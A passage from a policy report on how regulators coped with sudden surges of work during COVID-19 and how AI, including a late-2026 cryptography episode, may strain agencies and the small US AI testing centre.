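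The OSHA investigators who handled whistleblower retaliation complaints were also overloaded. They told DOL OIG that one person should have at most 20 open cases, but by 2020 some had 45. Before the pandemic, OSHA had begun testing faster screening and had moved old cases from busy regions to quieter ones. It did not do the same with the new complaints.

### Two emergency standards

OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without the usual consultation if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It declined to issue one in the spring of 2020, arguing that existing rules were adequate and that paperwork would distract hospitals. That left ordinary rulemaking, which takes more than seven years on average, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2022). OSHA had been working on a general standard for infectious diseases since 2010.

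A new administration reversed the decision, and OSHA issued an emergency standard for health care on 21 June 2021. By then, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), nearly half a million health workers had caught COVID-19 and more than 1,600 had died. OSHA had six months by law to replace the emergency standard with a permanent one, but it missed the deadline. In December 2021 it stopped enforcing everything except the record-keeping and reporting rules. The science and the official health advice kept changing, so OSHA reopened its consultation in 2022. It sent a draft to the White House budget office that December and abandoned the rule in January 2025, saying its staff would do more good by finishing the general standard.

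OSHA's second emergency standard, issued on 5 November 2021, was much broader. It required employers with 100 or more workers to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022), one appeals court suspended the standard the day after it was issued, another restored it on 17 December, and the Supreme Court suspended it again on 13 January 2022. OSHA then withdrew it.

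The Court objected that the standard covered 84.2 million workers whatever their jobs were. It said OSHA could plainly regulate workplaces where the work itself raised the risk of infection, such as laboratories that handle the virus or especially crowded workplaces. A narrower standard for meat plants and warehouses would therefore have had a much better chance of surviving. It would have protected fewer people, and OSHA would have had to justify its choice of industries. But the broad rule took months of work and never came fully into force.

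### Unemployment offices

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal oversight. The Labor Department pays the states' administrative costs largely according to how many claims they handle, so this funding falls when jobs are plentiful. It went from $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, a drop of about a third after inflation, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). The formula therefore reduced states' capacity in the years when they could have prepared for a recession.

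On 27 March 2020 Congress created three temporary unemployment programmes in the CARES Act, its main relief law. One added $600 a week to every benefit, and another paid people whose ordinary benefits had run out. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered the self-employed and others the states had never insured. It brought the states a second wave of claims, which can be seen in figures for the six states that GAO studied.

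| | New claims, March–May 2019 | New claims, March–May 2020, including the self-employed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 73,151 | 2,493,233 | 34 times |
| Florida | 73,344 | 2,013,785 | 27 times |
| Massachusetts | 60,438 | 1,507,864 | 25 times |
| Minnesota | 39,072 | 781,396 | 20 times |
| Arizona | 56,999 | 839,094 | 15 times |
| Wyoming | 3,721 | 44,299 | 12 times |

No state could hire enough staff to keep up with claims. Florida nearly doubled its staff and still fell behind. Minnesota calculated from the federal staffing formula that it needed about 4,000 people, but its officials considered hiring that many impractical. States borrowed workers from their tax departments and hired contractors, but a new claims adjudicator in Arizona normally needed six to eight weeks of training. Minnesota gave new staff the simple telephone questions and kept its experienced staff for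 difficult claims. Callers in all six states still waited hours to speak to someone.

Old software made the delays worse. Many states ran systems built in the 1970s, and programmers had to add rules for the self-employed, who had no employer to confirm their earnings. After the CARES Act became law, states took an average of 25 days to pay the first $600 supplement, 38 days to pay the first self-employed claimant and 50 days to pay the first extended benefit. States with modern systems started the extended benefits 15 days sooner than the others, and payments to the self-employed 8 days sooner. By comparison, the Labor Department said a new benefit programme would normally take at least 30 months to set up.

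Congress let self-employed claimants certify for themselves that the pandemic had put them out of work. On 26 May 2020 DOL OIG (2020) warned that this invited fraud. Congress did not require proof of past employment until the end of December. Twenty states also failed to check claims against federal databases of new hires and immigration status, although the rules required it.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a later report with the same short title, estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. The Labor Department replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates" the loss and criticised its sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO had earlier made a rough extrapolation of more than $60 billion from the lowest official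 fraud rate, and states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments. The true figure is uncertain by tens of billions of dollars, although nobody disputes that fraud was widespread.

### Lending through the banks

The Small Business Administration (SBA) usually guarantees a modest number of bank loans. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, which the CARES Act also created, it had to get hundreds of billions of dollars to small firms before they laid off their workers. The money went out in these steps:

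1. A firm applied to a bank or other lender for about two and a half months of its payroll costs, and certified that it was eligible.
2. The lender checked the paperwork briefly and made the loan with its own money. The government guaranteed the whole amount and paid the lender a fee.
3. If the firm spent the money mainly on wages, the government repaid the lender and the firm owed nothing.

The SBA let lenders approve loans, which immediately gave it the use of thousands of offices and their staff. The programme opened on 3 April 2020, a week after the law passed, and used up its first $349 billion in 13 days. The agency said it had processed more than 14 years' worth of loans in that time. But lenders earned a fee on bad loans as well as good ones and could rely on the borrower's word without being liable if it was false, so they had an incentive to approve loans quickly and almost none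 to check them carefully.

The SBA eventually built a four-step process to catch fraud, which included automatic screening of applications and manual review of suspicious ones. GAO found that the agency had approved $525 billion of an eventual $800 billion before the full process was working. The agency also lent $385 billion directly to firms through a separate disaster loan programme, including $210 billion before the full checks began.

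The Small Business Administration (SBA) inspector general's *Report 23-09* (2023) estimates that more than $200 billion, at least 17 percent of the money in the Paycheck Protection Program and the disaster loan programme, went to potentially fraudulent applicants. The SBA objected that the estimate was far too high. CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* gives the split as $64 billion for the Paycheck Protection Program, about 8 percent of that programme, and $136 billion for disaster loans, roughly a third of theirs.

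Delegation to the banks was probably not the main cause of the losses, because the disaster programme, which the SBA ran itself, did much worse. Banks already knew many of their borrowers and had to confirm the identity of new ones, while the disaster programme depended more on the SBA's own weak checks. The two programmes also attracted different applicants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using banks.

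### Was speed worth the losses?

The case for paying first and checking later is that delay would have done more harm than fraud. A restaurant that closed in April could not use a loan in July, and an unemployed worker had rent to pay. GAO reviewed 30 studies of extra unemployment benefits in the pandemic and earlier downturns, and concluded that the benefits helped stabilise the economy and had only a limited effect on people's return to work.

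The evidence on the Paycheck Protection Program is less favourable. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimated that the program saved two to three million years of employment, at $170,000 to $257,000 per year saved. Only about a quarter to a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to owners and shareholders of firms that would have kept their staff anyway. Even legitimate loans were poorly targeted, because the government had no quick way to tell which firms were in trouble.

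Paying first also relies on the government recovering the money afterwards. The House Committee on Small Business's *COVID 19 Pandemic Loan Fraud Staff Report* describes this as the plan for the loans. By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment benefits, about 1 percent of GAO's estimate. Banks, investigators and the SBA had recovered nearly $30 billion from the loan programmes, which is better but still a small part of the estimated loss. The SBA also sent its inspector general more than 669,000 suspicious loans, far more than any such office could investigate individually.

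Some checks would have taken almost no time, because the government already had the data. Before the first payment, a computer can compare a claimant's Social Security number with lists of dead people and prisoners, or with claims in other states. Labor Department auditors later ran such comparisons and found $45.6 billion in unemployment benefits linked to numbers that belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, were used in several states or were filed with suspicious email addresses. Not every match was fraud, since some people had worked in two states, but it would have been reasonable to hold those claims for a closer look.

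In 2021 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) launched two grant programmes, one for restaurants and one for theatres and other venues, with fraud checks built in from the start. Its report *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) estimates that fraud rates in both were well below 1 percent. The SBA was judging its own work, and both programmes were far smaller than its pandemic loan programmes. The checks also slowed payments. By early June 2021 the venue programme had paid very few applicants, more than five months after Congress created it.

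Late or crude checks can do harm too. Around the end of 2020, California suspended payments on more than a million unemployment claims that looked suspicious, and more than half turned out to be legitimate. The SBA also lacked access to the federal directory of new hires, which GAO later used to find suspicious borrowers, and only Congress could grant it.

Britain tried both self-certification and checks against existing records at the same time. Its Bounce Back Loan Scheme worked much like the American one, with quick bank loans, a full government guarantee and borrowers who certified their own eligibility. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the government expected to lose about £4.9 billion, or 11 percent of the loans, to fraud, and that checks for firms applying to several banks began a month after the scheme opened. The furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of workers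 with nothing to do, used payroll records that the tax authority already had. Employers could claim only for people who were on those records before the government announced the scheme, so some people who had just changed jobs got nothing. The scheme opened a month after the announcement, and the tax authority estimated that the scheme lost about 5 percent to error and fraud. The two loss estimates used different methods.

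Self-certification was probably unavoidable in the first weeks of April 2020. It was much harder to justify by the summer, after the inspectors general had given clear warnings and the most desperate applicants had been paid. The largest avoidable losses came from the months when governments kept using an emergency rule they had meant to last a few weeks.

### When every state needed the same masks

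American states lend each other people and equipment through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. A governor declares an emergency and asks for specific help, other states make offers, and the two sides agree on the cost before anyone travels. The borrowing state pays this cost and recognises the visitors' professional licences. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, states sent about 66,000 people through the compact, most of them National Guard troops.

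The compact also allows a state to keep whatever it reasonably needs to protect itself. This hardly matters in a hurricane, but in March 2020 every governor expected to need every nurse, mask and ventilator within weeks. Some western states still lent ventilators in April, when they could see that their outbreaks were smaller than they had feared. Oregon sent New York 140 ventilators, and California lent 500 to the national stockpile for states in greater need. This fits the models of ventilator sharing described earlier.

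The Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and equipment, was meant for such emergencies. But it had given out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and Congress had never paid to replace them. Health officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion of these masks in a severe pandemic year, and the stockpile held at most about 1 percent of that. Officials at first divided much of the equipment by population instead of need, so states with few patients received supplies while New York's hospitals were running out. By early April the stockpile had shipped about 90 percent of its protective equipment.

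States then competed for supplies with each other, hospitals and the federal government. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared it to bidding on eBay against every other state. Massachusetts lost an order of about three million masks when federal officials took them at a port, and later used a football team's aircraft to collect a shipment from China.

High prices gave manufacturers a reason to make more masks, and some firms switched production. But new production lines take months to set up, and until then a state's higher bid mostly moved masks from one state to another. War contractors had done much the same when they marked every order A-1. A national buyer could have divided the supply by need, as the Controlled Materials Plan divided steel, but only with reliable figures on which hospitals were short. Seven northeastern states agreed to buy equipment together in May 2020, after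 the worst of their first wave had passed.

### Rules set aside in hospitals

Federal officials had an easier tool for hospitals and nursing homes. When the president and the health secretary have both declared an emergency, the secretary can waive many of the conditions for payment by Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. From March 2020 the agency that runs them issued more than 200 waivers. Many were "blanket" waivers, which covered every provider automatically. Hospitals could put beds in gymnasiums, doctors could charge for video visits to patients at home, and nursing homes could use aides who had not finished the usual training.

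A blanket waiver is about the easiest class decision a regulator can make, because it reduces work for both the regulator and the regulated firm. But nobody may notice when the waived rule was needed. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had also suspended routine nursing home inspections, and by the end of May 2021, 71 percent of homes had gone at least 16 months without one. When inspectors returned, they found residents with bedsores, weight loss and depression. In April 2022 the agency announced that it would end several of the nursing home waivers, a year before the emergency was over. It could not determine how much of the harm came from the waivers and how much came from the disease and staff shortages.

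Most of the remaining waivers ended with the public health emergency in May 2023. A few became permanent because they had worked well and had defenders. Congress permanently allowed Medicare patients to get mental health care by video at home, and a 2024 rule lets clinics keep giving stable patients several weeks of take-home methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction. Congress extended the wider Medicare rules on video visits only for short periods, and they lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025.

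### Britain's other emergency

A single national government could have avoided the bidding between states, but it can still neglect one danger while preparing for another, as Britain's did. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first findings, published in July 2024, that the country had been ill prepared. The government had planned mainly for influenza and had assumed that it could not stop the disease spreading, so it had thought little about testing, contact tracing or the effects of a lockdown. The government's main strategy dated from 2011. A large exercise in 2016 had exposed serious weaknesses, and officials had not finished acting on the results when the pandemic began.

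One reason the UK was unready for the pandemic was that from 2018 the government moved staff from pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without an agreement. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this work had also helped, because officials had learned where the country's medicines came from and how to keep them moving. That may well be true of medicines, but officials could not return to the unfinished pandemic plans before the virus arrived. The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body to tell ministers when preparations had slipped.

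## How far AI is disrupting many sectors at once

COVID-19 overwhelmed many agencies in the same few weeks. AI also affects many sectors, but it has been spreading for years, and some sectors have adopted it much faster than others. Regulators can treat AI much like earlier technologies if its effects keep arriving gradually, but the war, the oil shocks and the pandemic are better precedents if those effects start to hit many sectors at once.

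### A century of change in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. Governments would then have to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons, the concentration of power and the moral standing of AI systems.

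MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that version, the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. History would turn out the same if everything sped up equally, but people would not think or learn any faster, and legislatures and courts would still work to their usual calendars. They compare this to a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At this pace, seventy years of new technology would arrive in the seven years it takes to write an ordinary American workplace safety rule.

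The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has five steps:

1. AI's research effort grows much faster than humanity's. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Developers cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together these multiply the effort about 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. This step depends on both trends continuing for some years.
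2. AI becomes able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, on the same scale as the world's human researchers. The authors think this is likely within two decades and possible much sooner. It depends on models learning to do long, open-ended work as well as short tasks with clear answers.
3. The effort keeps growing after that. In a cautious scenario it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. In a faster one, AI also improves its own software and the effort grows 25-fold a year. The authors give this self-improvement roughly even odds, but the cautious scenario does not need it.
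4. The extra effort produces new technology, though with diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. The authors calculate that effort must grow at least 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.
5. Human decisions do not speed up enough to match, even with AI advisers.

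The argument can hold even if there are large errors in the growth rates. Research effort would grow 10,000-fold in a decade if it multiplied by about 2.5 each year, and the cautious scenario has it multiplying by five. The second step matters more, because if people still have to choose the research questions and judge the results, their time limits the pace however many copies of a model are running.

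MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the objection that drug trials and physical experiments cannot go much faster. They say total progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. This protects their claim about the total but makes it less useful for predicting regulators' workloads. Progress in mathematics does not bring a medicines regulator new applications, so one agency could be overwhelmed while another sees little change.

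Mathematics has gone largely as they expected. In a joint statement with two other cyber offices on 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, credited the latest American models with solving some of the most complex open problems in mathematics.

### Why slow organisations might spread the change out

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the opposing case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. An AI may find a promising drug in a week, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which said that AI's use lags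 decades behind its invention in many fields, largely for safety reasons.

Kapoor and colleagues also dispute the second step of the MacAskill and Moorhouse argument. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. This is direct evidence about research, but the results could change with the next generation of models, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly.

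Both sides agree that institutions are slow. Kapoor and colleagues think this delays AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think it leaves governments behind. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Which side is right about regulators depends partly on whether organisations must adopt AI before regulators feel its effects. If a hospital has not bought an AI system, its regulator has nothing to review. But one person with a chatbot can send an agency a long legal complaint today, before any organisation changes. Slow adoption also gives no protection when an organisation needs to adopt a defence.

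### Adoption by sector

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. In the autumn of 2023, the same survey found fewer than 4 percent of businesses using AI. Some of the increase comes from a change in the survey question, which first covered only AI used to produce goods or services and later covered AI used in any business function.

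Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most American firms still do not report using AI. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument and suggests that AI is affecting sectors partly in sequence, starting with computing and publishing, which have fewer specialised regulators than medicine or banking.

But the survey counts a two-person shop the same as a national bank, even though the bank can put an AI system in front of millions of customers in a day. Using AI also doesn't always create work for a regulator. A restaurant doesn't need permission to write its menus with a chatbot, but a single company that wants its AI to prescribe medicine can occupy a health department for months.

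### More of the old questions

Much of the work that AI creates for regulators is work they already know how to do. Software that reads medical scans is the oldest example. Stanford University's AI Index reports that the FDA authorised six AI-enabled devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023. By mid-2025 the FDA's list had about 1,250, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. The growth was fast, but the FDA had years to adjust to it. Almost all the devices went through the usual route, in which a maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year that way, so the AI devices authorised in 2023 were less than a tenth of the total.

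Requests to connect to the electricity grid have grown much faster. Data centres that train and run AI use as much power as a small city, and the grid operator has to study whether the local network can supply each one. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large users for about 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and for more than 200 gigawatts a year later. Most of the requests came from data centres. The highest demand ERCOT had ever met was about 85 gigawatts, in August 2023.

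Much of that queue will never be built because developers often apply in several places for one project. Like the war contractors who marked every order A-1, they do this because asking costs little and may get them power sooner. In June 2025 Texas began to correct this with a law that requires developers to pay at least $100,000 per study and disclose duplicate requests. The queue of power plants waiting to connect also predates the AI boom. It had reached about 2,600 gigawatts nationally by the end of 2023, mostly solar, batteries and wind.

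AI has contributed less to the new work at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner could restart only with the commission's approval. But the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan had begun seeking a restart a year earlier, and TerraPower's application for a new reactor in Wyoming came out of a federal programme that began in 2020. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so some of the pressure comes from the deadline rather than the number of applications.

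The evidence is weakest for documents that AI helps to write, because the offices that receive them rarely know who or what wrote them:

- The Patent Office had about 550,000 unexamined applications in 2018 and more than 830,000 at the start of 2025. Much of that growth came before AI drafting tools were common, and the office also had trouble keeping examiners. It does not generally require applicants to say whether AI drafted an application.
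- The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that do not exist. It had more than 700 entries by December 2025, most of them from that year. The list covers only the errors that judges noticed and wrote about, so it cannot show how many filings AI wrote.
- US agencies must invite public comments on draft rules and answer the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million on its internet rules, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The senders did not need a language model for this. Two years later Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early one to send 1,001 different comments to a federal health consultation, more than half of the total. In a test, people could not reliably tell them from human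 ones. He then withdrew them.

AI makes false comments more varied, which may matter more than their number. Staff can sort a million copies of one letter in minutes, and the agency needs to answer the point only once. If every letter is worded differently, someone has to work out that they make the same point. AI can help with that too, so the extra work may be modest. Courts have a harder problem because a judge must read each filing and decide each case.

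Hurried examiners grant more patents, so a surge of well-drafted applications would probably do harm even if the Patent Office kept up with it. The office already knows what a good answer looks like, so the remedies for this kind of load are familiar, such as more staff, fees, templates and class decisions.

### Questions nobody had answered

The few other cases have no settled answer. Utah officials waived the rule that a licensed clinician must write a prescription, and let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a second pilot began there on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

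A health department can easily handle a few hundred acne patients, but it is harder to decide how often an AI that prescribes for them may be wrong, who is liable when it is, and whether the state or the FDA is in charge. The jurisdiction is unclear because states license the people who practise medicine and the FDA approves devices, and an AI that prescribes resembles both. Hiring a thousand more reviewers would not settle these questions, because somebody with authority has to choose the answers first. The FDA had a similar problem in November 2025, when its outside advisers met to discuss chatbots for mental health. It had not yet authorised any mental health device that used generative AI, so it had no earlier device to compare a new one with.

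Driverless cars raise regulatory questions because American agencies regulate drivers and vehicles separately. By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one of its cars for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead. Federal safety standards also assume a driver, so a maker that wants to leave out the mirrors or the steering wheel needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The delivery company Nuro waited about 16 months for one.

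Some of the new questions AI raises need to be settled only once. In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system as the inventor. The US Patent Office refused, and in August 2022 a federal appeals court agreed that an inventor must be a human being. The dispute took three years, but examiners can now apply the ruling to every similar application in minutes.

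New questions cause regulators the most trouble when thousands of cases raise them before anyone has answered them, as happened to the Federal Power Commission after the Phillips decision. Medicine and driving have so far avoided this problem, largely because hospitals and car makers move slowly and need permission first. Kapoor and colleagues are right about those fields, at least for now.

### One weakness and the same task everywhere

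After a discovery in mathematics in December 2026, almost every sector had the same urgent job to do. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and confirm who sent a message. Banks, hospitals, phone companies and government departments mostly use the same few methods, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves. The security of these methods depends on nobody knowing a quick way to solve certain mathematical problems.

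A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that much of today's encryption relies on, but nobody has built one big enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, in 2024. Governments had already given organisations years to switch.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them and organisations have to replace the methods themselves. The companies said that the new NIST standards do not share the weaknesses and that the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the affected methods or explain how they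 had found the flaws.

The announcement came at the end of a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, helped to set in order:

- On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On 1 December British financial regulators told banks to prepare contingency plans for weak encryption. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported that the existing deadlines would stay the same.
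- On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move at once. With two other offices, it also said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The Bank of England told lenders the same day to move faster.
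- On 3 December NIST said it would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. The Swiss financial regulator told its banks to plan ahead, after a survey found that some had no concrete strategy.
- On 5 December the two AI companies confirmed that the unpublished discoveries were theirs.

People confused two separate cryptography findings that were in the news. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to the attack that Anthropic had published two days before. The joint statement called the two unrelated, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) then distinguished the findings. The published attack weakens confidence in the new standards without breaking them, while the secret findings concern methods in use today. Meanwhile, investors sold Bitcoin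 and bought shares in cybersecurity firms.

The task is almost the same for a power company as for a bank. Otto reports that the NSA told operators to list everywhere they use public-key methods, modernise the systems that issue digital certificates, identify equipment they cannot update, and move web services to a current security protocol. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that operators must also find and remove unapproved methods, some of them common on websites. The NSA wrote this for classified and military networks, but the joint statement also addressed communications, finance, energy and health care.

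The deadlines vary widely. Most of those below come from *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data* (Sexton, 2026).

| Who must switch | By when |
|---|---|
| Sellers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, for secret keys on their most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
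| US agencies, for digital signatures on those systems | 31 December 2031 |
| British organisations, for critical systems | 2031 |
| British organisations, for everything else | 2035 |

Causes other than AI also contributed to this urgency. *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* (Pape, 2026) reported in July that two executive orders had brought the federal deadlines forward to 2030, after research earlier in the year lowered estimates of the computing power needed to break today's encryption. In September, *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (Meghji, 2026) argued that the hardest deadline for American banks came from foreign supervisors and from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The discoveries therefore left less time for a switch that had already begun. If NIST had not finished its new standards in 2024, regulators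 could not have told anyone what to switch to.

When many sectors are disrupted by the same cause, one decision can also cover many of them, and NIST's cryptography standards come close to allowing this. A Federal Trade Commission rule, for example, requires American mortgage lenders to encrypt customers' data in line with "current cryptographic standards". When NIST retires an old method, that duty probably changes without the commission having to write a new rule. But no central office can carry out the change itself, because only the hospitals and utilities themselves can find the old methods in their equipment.

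The affected sectors will all need the same small group of cryptographers and equipment suppliers at about the same time, so they will have little help to offer each other. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that a rushed cryptographic switch would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down in the process.

These events support parts of both arguments about the pace of change. AI models made discoveries in a field where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected rapid progress, and within a week regulators in several countries were issuing warnings about them. The switch will still take years because organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But slow change does not reduce the disruption here, because an organisation stays exposed until it has switched. Meghji adds that adversaries are already recording encrypted financial traffic,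 which they could read later if they learn to break the encryption.

Replacing old encryption is familiar work, although the deadline is now shorter. It is less familiar for regulators to order the work without knowing which methods are weak, as most had to do. Those regulators cannot say which systems to replace first, so banks and hospitals have to guess. Among the guesses Soghoian collected, one cryptography engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target was a common type of elliptic curve, while the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

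The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a method before people have switched would help attackers. But NIST didn't name any algorithms in its statement, and Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them.

International bodies have the same difficulty. Martin Moloney, a senior official at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, said on 3 December that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, he explained that member governments treat encryption as a matter of national security and may disagree about what banks should do.

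## The staff, powers and institutions governments have for AI oversight

Few regulators can test an advanced AI model themselves. A medicines agency or bank supervisor that wants to know what a new model can do usually has to ask its developer or one of a few specialist government offices, much as bank regulators relied on the NSA and NIST for expertise on encryption. The specialist AI offices are new and mostly small, and in the United States their powers changed several times during 2026.

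### The American testing centre

The main American office is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its staff evaluate the safety and capabilities of advanced models.

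CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 in pay, benefits and overheads, its budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being. He was still doing both jobs in November. The centre had meanwhile stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

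In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with Lutnick's department had prompted the move.

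Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the first worry is hard to dismiss because the centre has been silent since the summer, and outsiders can no longer compare its findings with what officials say about a model.

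Part of the problem is that no statute establishes the centre, so officials could change its name, leadership and reporting line within a year without asking Congress. In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### Fewer specialists in the agencies

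Sector regulators have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to prescribe acne medicine or drive a lorry, because even a much larger testing centre could not. Many of these regulators lost staff in 2025. The federal personnel office counted about 317,000 people leaving the government that year and 68,000 joining, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce.

Some of the people who lost their jobs understood new technology. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed many recent recruits, including reviewers of medical devices, and called some of the reviewers back within days. In April the health department cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said it would spare reviewers and inspectors, but they lost many of their support staff. The road safety agency dismissed around 30 people, many from the small office that assesses automated driving. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency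 (CISA), which helps companies and other agencies defend their networks, lost about a third of its staff.

The February dismissals affected employees in their first year or two of service. Agencies had begun recruiting AI specialists in earnest only in late 2023, so those specialists were probably at greater risk of dismissal than most employees.

The government has tried to rebuild some of this expertise. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which planned to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years each. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 order gave the personnel office until 1 August to widen the hiring routes for the force's cybersecurity specialists. Agencies also use AI to save time. The FDA, for example, gave its reviewers a chatbot in 2025. But a former official's commentary for Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government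 capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that rebuilding expertise has to start now.

The cuts' effect on decisions is still hard to measure. Such damage can take years to appear, as it did with patents and thrifts, so normal review times in 2026 would not prove the cuts did no harm.

### Congress's lost advisers

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in the early 1970s to give it its own technical advice on subjects such as acid rain and lie detectors. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, when it had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million. That budget was more than twice what CAISI gets now, even before adjusting for inflation.

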